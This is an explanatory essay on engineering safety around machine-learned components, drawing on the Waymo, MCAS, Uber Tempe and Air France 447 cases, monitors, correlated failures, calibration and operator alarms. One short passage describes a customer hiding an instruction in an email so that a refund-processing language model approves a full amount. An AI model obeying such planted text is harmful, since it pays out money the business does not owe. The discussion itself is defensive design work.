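The edges of a domain such as "freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area" move whenever a road crew puts out cones, even though the domain looks fixed on a map. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six events in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had done both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and had updated the software on all affected cars by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that passengers could take freeway rides again from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

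Closed-lane incidents happened again in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came after Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement to the broadcaster KQED, its spokesperson called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department also pointed to a car that seemed to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the United States and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it was still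 working on a fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

The two causes that Waymo gave for the spring incidents call for different requirements. Failure to recognise a construction zone is a perception error, for which developers can set a target. The order of priority between hazards is a rule that engineers can write down and review. Besides cameras, a road authority's schedule of planned closures can also show where the domain ends, but it does not help when police hold back traffic without notice.

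Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and described them as "largely isolated". To judge that description, one would need to know how many times the cars wrongly entered a closed lane per thousand closures encountered. Waymo's good crash record cannot replace that measure because it is an average over all its driving, like the detector's 99.5 percent. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, before it reopens the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requirement is scenario-based but, as Potter reports it, has no numerical target.

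### Constraints from hazard analysis

STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, can produce requirements even when nobody can specify the learned component. Analysts turn a hazard, such as a car moving at speed where people are working on the road, into a requirement that the car must not do this. For the command to brake, they would then ask what happens if the car does not brake at the cones, brakes only after entering the closed lane, or speeds up again before the construction zone ends.

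Each answer leads to a requirement, often for something other than the network. For instance, the car might have to keep its speed low until a map or a remote operator confirms that the zone has ended. The car still has to find out that people are working there, but analysts now know what information the system needs and can look for other sources of it. STPA can establish that a car must slow down when it might be in a closure, but it does not supply error rates, so developers still have to decide how often the car may miss one.

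Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a component that is much harder to specify, a language model that works as an agent inside an AI company. He analyzed a published scenario involving the model, the staff and the monitoring software. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops and internal discussions, but Mylius found no description of a systematic way to identify hazards. He concluded that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to complement or check the companies' existing methods.

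Mylius's demonstration is small. It concentrated on one of 18 hazards in a single scenario, and experts working without STPA might have found the same causes. He also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is better evidence that the method finds real problems, although that estimate was made in hindsight and the pilot was about keeping a service running, not about a learned component.

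## Treating perception outputs as untrusted sensor data

A detector that meets all its developers' requirements will still sometimes miss a person or report one who is not there. Engineers therefore have to decide how much the rest of the car should do based on its output. They faced the same question with sensors long before they used machine-learned components, and their rule was that no single sensor's reading may trigger a dangerous action.

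### How MCAS broke the rule

US regulations require that an airliner be able to continue flying and land safely after any single failure in its flight controls, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilots. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned commentary on the website of the US Senate's commerce committee, argues that the first version of MCAS broke this requirement and two related ones. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the regulations.

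The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, a workshop had miscalibrated the vane during a repair and nobody noticed. The fault also triggered MCAS on the flight before the crash, but that crew switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. In effect, the pilots were the second check on the vane, and the crews of both accident flights could not provide that check. When the FAA reviewed the repaired design, it required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out a procedure.

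### How the repaired version works

The flight control computers now compare readings from both vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because manufacturing tolerances and the airflow on the two sides of the aircraft can make the readings from two working vanes differ slightly. A much lower threshold would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a much higher one would let MCAS act on a bad reading.

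If the vanes agree, the software takes the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. With a previous result of 3 degrees and new readings of 4 and 8, it uses 4. This reduces the effect of a vane whose reading swings back and forth, but never far enough to fail the comparison.

The repair also limits the damage from an error that gets past these checks. MCAS can move the stabilizer at most 2.5 degrees each time the angle of attack rises too high. Another limit ensures that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

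The comparison has one exception. If a vane's electrical circuit fails, the aircraft detects the fault and MCAS continues with only the other vane. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause only one limited movement.

Boeing also added a monitor for the computers. Each computer recalculates the other's stabilizer commands and steps in if the results differ for a total of one second. Because both calculations use the same sensor data, this monitor can catch a faulty chip but not a faulty sensor vane.

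The comparison works because the vanes measure the same quantity, seldom fail together, and feed a function that the aircraft can do without. Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the software has to stop using both. Losing MCAS as a result is acceptable because it mainly changes how heavy the control column feels in conditions that airliners rarely enter, and tests confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the regulations without it. Switching off a car's perception at 45 miles per hour is much more dangerous.

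### Applying the rule to a pedestrian detector

The rule still applies to learned detectors, because a wrong output can affect the brakes as directly as a wrong angle affected the stabilizer. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine-learned models, recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and assuming that any prediction may be wrong. The detector's confidence score cannot replace outside checks, because even a highly confident prediction can be wrong.

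Before the detector runs, conventional code can check whether an image is very dark, blurred or low in contrast. If it is, the car can slow down or rely on other sensors.

Range and physics checks apply to perception outputs. A pedestrian cannot be six metres tall or float above the road. If a camera takes 30 frames per second and a reported person moves two metres between frames, that implies a speed of 60 metres per second, so the software has probably confused two people or misjudged the distance. These checks catch impossible reports, but they cannot reveal a person the detector missed, because there is no value to check.

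Checks over time can help with some of those misses. If the detector finds a person in ten frames and not in the eleventh, the person is probably still there, and the software should keep an estimated position for a while. But the protection is weaker than the number of frames suggests. Someone in dark clothes on an unlit road looks much the same in every frame, so a detector that misses them once may well miss them for several seconds.

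A different type of sensor gives a better cross-check. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and works in the dark, so it can support the broader requirement to brake for any obstacle, whatever it is. Engineers must also decide beforehand what happens when sensor readings conflict. A second sensor does not help if the software overrides its readings, as Cruise's software did with the lidar data before its car hit the bus.

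### Monitors and simple fallbacks

Engineers can put many of these checks into a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that checks a component during operation and raises an alarm or switches to a safe fallback. A monitor does not always have to check the component's output directly. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a learned model controls a train's speed, and a separate safety controller brakes if a gyroscope detects that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve.

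In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, a simpler one stands by, and a monitor switches between them. The complex controller can contain learned components that nobody can fully verify, but the simple controller and the monitor must be small enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The monitor must also switch early enough for the simple controller to recover.

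For a car, the simple controller might just brake in its lane. If the car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a stopping distance of:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 45 miles per hour (about 20 metres per second), with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 39 metres. The monitor compares this with the length of clear road that lidar measures ahead, and brakes when the clear road gets too short. But braking is not always a safe fallback, as the stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco showed.

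A conventional software monitor that checks planned actions protects better against bad driving decisions than against bad perception. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a system's model of its surroundings from the rules it uses to predict what will happen next. The monitor can check a planned action against that model, but if a learned component built the model and left out a pedestrian, the check will pass. As Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". The monitor needs its own source of information, which lidar can supply for solid objects but not for the meaning of a police officer's hand signal.

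When a monitor has to use learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing simpler or different monitors around that monitor in layers, ending with conventional ones. They warn that monitors add complexity and can introduce hazards. They also recommend recording breaches of lesser limits, such as a one-metre gap between the car and any pedestrian. Frequent breaches by one car might mean it has a dirty sensor, while frequent breaches across a fleet indicate a flaw in the design.

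### Why a second detector adds less than expected

Adding a second detector gives less protection when both detectors can fail for the same reason. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that makes both fail, such as a pose missing from both training sets, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause defeats several supposedly independent parts, as happened with Ariane 5's two guidance units.

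If p is each detector's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

When the two detectors share a tenth of their misses, they miss together about 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Adding a third detector with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause makes all three miss, so reducing shared causes is far more useful than adding copies.

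The car also needs a rule for combining the detectors. If either can trigger the brakes, the car misses about one pedestrian in 10,000 but brakes for false alarms from both. If both must agree, false alarms become rarer, but the car misses about 1.9 pedestrians in 1,000, almost twice as many as with a single detector. MCAS did not have this problem, because doing nothing was safe. In a car, braking and failing to brake can both be dangerous, so requiring agreement before every forceful action is the wrong way to copy the aviation rule.

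### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently and the system could take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

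Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the data, 127 shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

In the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and an average pair failed together 13 times. Adding a second program would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. Comparing the two programs' outputs might catch somewhat more failures than this suggests, because two programs that fail on the same case can give different wrong answers.

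About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

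Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that a system with more versions might still reach the required reliability. When supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures.

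AI-written programs show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. According to Shape of Code, there were 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 6, 57 and 6. Changing the programming language evidently did little to prevent shared mistakes.

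### Correlated errors between neural networks

Both experiments tested hand-written programs, so their figures do not apply directly to pedestrian detectors, but there is good reason to expect a similar problem. According to *Planning for Mistakes*, models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes because they rely on the same misleading patterns. The chapter gives no measurement, and the one-in-ten figure above is only an illustration. The true share will depend on the two networks, their training data and the conditions on the road.

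Developers can test whether their own detectors fail independently by running both on the same labelled images and counting the shared misses. With 100,000 pedestrians, each detector in the example would miss about 100. Independence predicts 0.1 shared misses, so even ten would rule it out. Finding none would be much weaker evidence for independence, because that would also be likely if the true rate were one in 200,000, five times worse than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

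Using different sensors, training images and labelling teams should reduce the overlap, but it cannot remove difficulties that lie in the scene. A child behind a parked van is invisible to both the camera and the lidar, so the car can protect that child only by driving past slowly.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system, with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

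The software gave each object a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It used the label to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. By default, it did not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the pedestrian's past movement, but whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded that object's previous positions.

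| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
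| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms might trigger violent manoeuvres. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard while the employee took over, but it did not alert the employee. When the delay ended, the system still could not prevent the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

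Uber's braking limits would have hampered the system even without the delay. They allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, but let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching that maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained.

Two other layers of protection were missing. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the companies feared that their radars would interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Britain's Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy.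 The same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. The agency criticised Uber for removing the second employee from each car and for rarely checking what the remaining one was doing.

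None of the sensors reported a fault. Uber followed the old rule of using several types of sensor, but it combined their data into a single label and discarded the record of where the object had been when that label changed. The label was the least reliable information in the system. The positions were much more reliable, and together they would have shown something crossing the road towards the car's lane. A monitor that checked only whether the lane was clear would have reacted about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 28 metres ahead, which was too late for a comfortable stop. A monitor that also tracked sideways movement could have reacted seconds earlier.

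Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times faster and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own test, on the crash it had most reason to fix, so it is weak evidence about other situations. Most of the changes were to hand-written rules, so engineers could have made them without improving the classifier.

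### Wrong answers that look normal

Sensors, like classifiers, can produce wrong output that looks valid. The main reason to doubt that the sensor rule applies to classifiers is that a broken sensor is often easier to detect than a wrong classification, but this overstates how easy sensors are to check. The FAA distinguishes a vane that the aircraft has detected as failed from one that sends wrong data marked as valid. A broken wire causes the first kind of failure. The second kind can occur when a bird bends the vane or a workshop miscalibrates it, and the fault on the Lion Air flight was of this kind.

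Software can detect such a vane by subtracting its angle from the other vane's and comparing the difference with 5.5 degrees. Labels such as "bicycle" and "pedestrian" cannot be subtracted, and there is no engineering tolerance for how far apart they may be. Each label the car's software chose in Tempe was plausible on a road, but the sequence was not, because a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle. A consistency check could have treated the changes as a warning and slowed the car, but it would not have helped if the software had called the woman a vehicle throughout.

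The rule therefore works best on the parts of a detector's output that resemble sensor readings, such as position, size and speed, which engineers can compare with measurements from other instruments. For labels, they have to rely more on limiting the consequences of errors, as Boeing did when it restricted how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. A car can slow down near unidentified objects, and it can plan for the most dangerous plausible label instead of the most likely one. These measures work even when an error goes undetected, but they make the car slower and more hesitant.

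### End-to-end driving networks

Many of the checks described so far need a list of detected objects. An end-to-end driving network, which turns camera images into steering and speed commands or a planned path, may not produce one. Without one, if the car drives towards a person, the output doesn't show whether the network missed the person or detected them and planned badly.

Engineers can still check the commands with a monitor that rejects any path that leaves the road or requires an impossible turn. The monitor can also compare the path with the clear space that lidar or radar measures. This is the Simplex arrangement with a larger untrusted part. The monitor needs sensors and software that are separate from the network, so the developer has to keep a second, simpler perception system just for the monitor. If the car has only cameras, the monitor will probably need another neural network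 to interpret the same images, and the two networks could make the same errors.

Developers can also train the network to output, along with its commands, a list of the objects it has found. The list is useful for spotting obvious mistakes, but it does not prove that the commands depend on it. The network might list a pedestrian correctly and still produce a path through where that person is standing.

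### Language-model outputs passed to other software

A similar problem arises when developers connect a language model to ordinary software. Suppose a shop uses a model to read customers' emails and fill in a refund form, which a payment program then processes. A customer asks for a refund on a $48 order, and the model enters $480. The payment program checks that the amount is a positive number in the right format, then pays it. Like the test for a broken wire, this check catches malformed data but not a wrong value in the correct format.

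The shop can use the same protections as the car. Its order database is a separate source, so the payment program should look up the original price and refuse to refund more than that. A cap on automatic refunds limits the loss when the database is also wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends making actions reversible where possible, so the program could hold each payment for a day.

A second language model that reviews the first is a weaker check. According to the chapter, models that are largely independent and trained for different tasks are much less likely to err together. Two general-purpose models reading the same email may not meet that condition. If the customer hides an instruction in the email, such as a line telling the model to approve the full amount, it could mislead both. The instruction can't affect the order database as long as nothing in the email can change it.

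## Telling human operators when the automation is unreliable

A run-time monitor can slow a car automatically, but many systems leave the next step to a person, such as a pilot, a driver or a doctor reading a scan. Aviation developed four rules for these cases: automation should signal that it has failed, identify what failed, leave people time to respond, and not hand over control at the worst moment.

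### The accidents behind the rules

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists several accidents that show what happens without these rules. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control, which hid the problem from the crew. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive before the crew regained control. In 1996, the pilots of a Fokker 100 taking off from São Paulo got an alert that the autopilot had disconnected, when in fact a thrust reverser had deployed. The same year, a Birgenair 757 with faulty airspeed readings gave its crew an overspeed warning and, shortly afterwards, a stall warning. The contradiction apparently confused them, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

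Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show an "AOA disagree" alert when its two angle-of-attack vanes gave different readings. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing found the error in 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. Neither aircraft that crashed had a working alert. It might not have saved them, because it would have shown the crews that the vanes disagreed but not that MCAS was moving the stabilizer. Indonesian investigators thought the alert would have helped the mechanics, who did not know that the vane was faulty.

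On Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected at night, at cruising altitude, near storms. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds but the cockpit did not display this clearly, so the crew had to work out the cause from the symptoms. The stall warning made this harder. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had some time to respond, but they lacked the information they needed.

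### Errors without a fault

Conventional equipment reports a fault by comparing something with a known correct value. For example, it may find that a voltage is too low, a stored file has changed, or two vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees. These checks miss some faults, as the miscalibrated vane on the Lion Air aircraft shows, but engineers can usually say which faults a check will catch.

A learned component can be wrong even when nothing is broken. The National Academies attribute its errors partly to incomplete sensing, such as a person hidden behind a van, and partly to the statistical nature of learning. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post is correctly running the computation it learned in training, so a self-test of the computer will pass.

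In guidance published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that AI working closely with a pilot or controller should recognise three conditions: it is not functioning, it is functioning but its output is inappropriate, or the information it depends on is unreliable. Conventional checks can detect the first condition and often the third. Detecting the second with certainty would require already having the correct output, which would make the learned component unnecessary. Developers therefore have to estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, and the operator gets a warning based on that estimate rather than on a detected fault.

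### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is the probability that most classifiers already attach to their answers. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The National Academies apply the same requirement to more complicated outputs. If a component predicts, with 99 percent confidence, a set of places where a pedestrian might go, the set must include the true destination 99 percent of the time.

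To measure calibration, testers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
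|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

The calibration error is the average gap between the component's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 6 percentage points. An operator who trusts the 95 percent figure expects 30 mistakes in the first group's 600 cases, but the component makes 60.

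Overconfidence of this kind is common, but developers can often reduce it with little effort. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) divided a network's internal scores by a single number, chosen using held-out examples, before converting them to probabilities. For one image classifier, this cut the calibration error from more than 16 points to less than 2 without changing any of its answers. The National Academies say that calibration needs comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble what the component will process after deployment.

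That condition is hard to meet, and a low calibration error can still hide two problems. A detector that was right 81 percent of the time and assigned 81 percent confidence to every answer would have no calibration error, but its scores would not help the operator find the mistakes. A detector can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident at night, just as good average recall can hide missed pedestrians, so testers should measure calibration separately in each scenario.

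### Disagreement, novelty and abstention

Designers can get a second signal by training several networks on the same task, each with a different random start, and comparing their outputs. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 90, 85, 20, 95 and 10 percent. The average is 60 percent, as it would be if every estimate were 60 percent, but the wide spread suggests that the training data were insufficient to determine the answer. The National Academies use "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty from too little data and "aleatoric uncertainty" for uncertainty from causes such as sensor noise or an object that the camera cannot see.

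The two kinds of doubt call for different responses. More training images would help with the first kind, but only in a later version of the system. Brighter headlights or a closer view may help with the second kind immediately. Agreement between the networks is less informative than disagreement, because networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

An out-of-distribution detector, or novelty detector, raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. It usually measures how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, calls this kind of check essential for guaranteeing performance on new data.

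A drawback of using novelty detection to alert operators is that it measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the system's answer is wrong. A pedestrian detector may correctly recognise a person in an unfamiliar carnival costume but miss one in an ordinary grey coat at dusk. An alarm about the costume will seem pointless to the driver, and there may be no alarm about the person the detector missed.

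The component can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. If the detector in the table abstained below 90 percent confidence, it would answer 600 cases with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent when it answers all of them. Someone else would have to deal with the other 400, including 270 that the detector would have got right. This can work well in a clinic, where a doctor can look at an uncertain scan the same afternoon, but in a moving car, abstention has to trigger an automatic fallback.

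### Why most alarms are false

Like a detector for leaving the operating domain, a monitor for wrong outputs will mostly raise false alarms, because errors in a good component are rare. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is wrong. A monitor catches 95 percent of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the correct ones. In a million outputs:

- 100 are wrong, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are correct, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

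The monitor raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are genuine. That is 0.94 percent, or about 1 in 106. If r is the error rate, s the share of errors the monitor catches and f the share of correct outputs it flags, the share of genuine alarms is:

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Catching more errors hardly changes the result. A monitor that caught all 100 would still be right in only 1 percent of its alarms. Reducing false flags makes much more difference:

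| Correct outputs flagged | False alarms per million outputs | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor can flag only about one correct output in 10,000, so its false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the error rate of the component it is checking. This is hard to achieve if the monitor is itself a learned component.

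If the component gives one output a second, an operator would hear about 36 false alarms an hour, while a real error would occur about once every 2.8 hours. In practice, both would come in clusters because successive camera frames are similar, so developers can sound the alarm only when several outputs in a row look doubtful. That removes brief false alarms, but it delays genuine alarms and does little to prevent false ones caused by an unusual shadow that stays in view for ten seconds.

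The share of alarms that are correct also depends on where the monitor operates. If 1 output in 100 is wrong on unlit roads, 49 percent of the same monitor's alarms there are correct. Developers could therefore alert the driver only where the component is known to be weak. Elsewhere, they could use the alarm to trigger responses that do little harm when the alarm is false, such as easing off the accelerator or saving the images for engineers to examine.

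### What false alarms do to trust

Operators soon learn how often an alarm is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a computer task interrupted by alarms. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were genuine. About 90 percent of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of genuine alarms. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or none.

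If operators of the monitor above behaved the same way, they would respond to about 1 alarm in 100. Since they cannot tell genuine alarms from false ones, they would act on about one of the 95 errors that the monitor caught. This estimate extrapolates well below the 25 percent that the experiment tested, and the students had little at stake. Pilots who can check an alarm by glancing out of the window would probably respond more often. But the calculation shows why a monitor's detection rate is a poor guide to how many errors people will correct.

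An alarm that is nearly always right causes a different problem, because people begin to treat silence as proof that all is well. In 1980, the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry asked when operators come to rely on warning systems as their main source of information instead of a backup (reproduced in Gawron). With the monitor above, only about 1 silent output in 198,000 is wrong, so trusting silence is reasonable for any single output. But the monitor misses five errors in a million outputs, and an operator who has come to trust silence will not be checking for them. EASA expects this problem to get worse as AI becomes more reliable, since people will depend on it without understanding how it can fail.

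### How long people need to take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. The average was 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

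Average takeover times are a poor basis for design, because the system has to be safe for slow drivers too. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when they were busy with another task. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so the longest times are probably longer than people need in an emergency.

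Operators can respond quickly to a warning but still respond badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner, but their driving was generally worse. Similarly, one of the pilots of Air France 447 began to pull the nose up within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, before the crew had understood what was wrong.

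Participants in these experiments knew they were in a study of automated driving and usually received a takeover request within an hour. Drivers who have commuted for months without one may well react more slowly, so the figures are best treated as a lower limit on the warning time drivers need. If a perception system first flags its output as unreliable one second before a collision, the vehicle cannot rely on the driver to respond, however clear the alarm is.

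### Whether showing uncertainty helps

A continuous display of the automation's confidence could prepare people before an alarm sounds. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested one in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, with 59 drivers in a simulator where snow gradually made the automation less able to cope. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when needed, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less, which was appropriate in those conditions.

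The display worked because the drivers could see the road and steer for themselves. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which people had no such advantage. With help from a model, 72 online participants predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more when it was high and less when it was low, but seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too, so when participants rejected its doubtful answers, they had nothing better to replace them with.

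Before adding a confidence display, developers should test whether people do better than the component on the cases it marks as uncertain. A radiologist who can see a patient's earlier scans might do better, but a remote operator looking at the same dark camera image as the network probably won't.

How a language model words its confidence affects how people respond. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

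Phrases that express uncertainty help only if they appear with the answers that are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's judgement of whether the answers were correct. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

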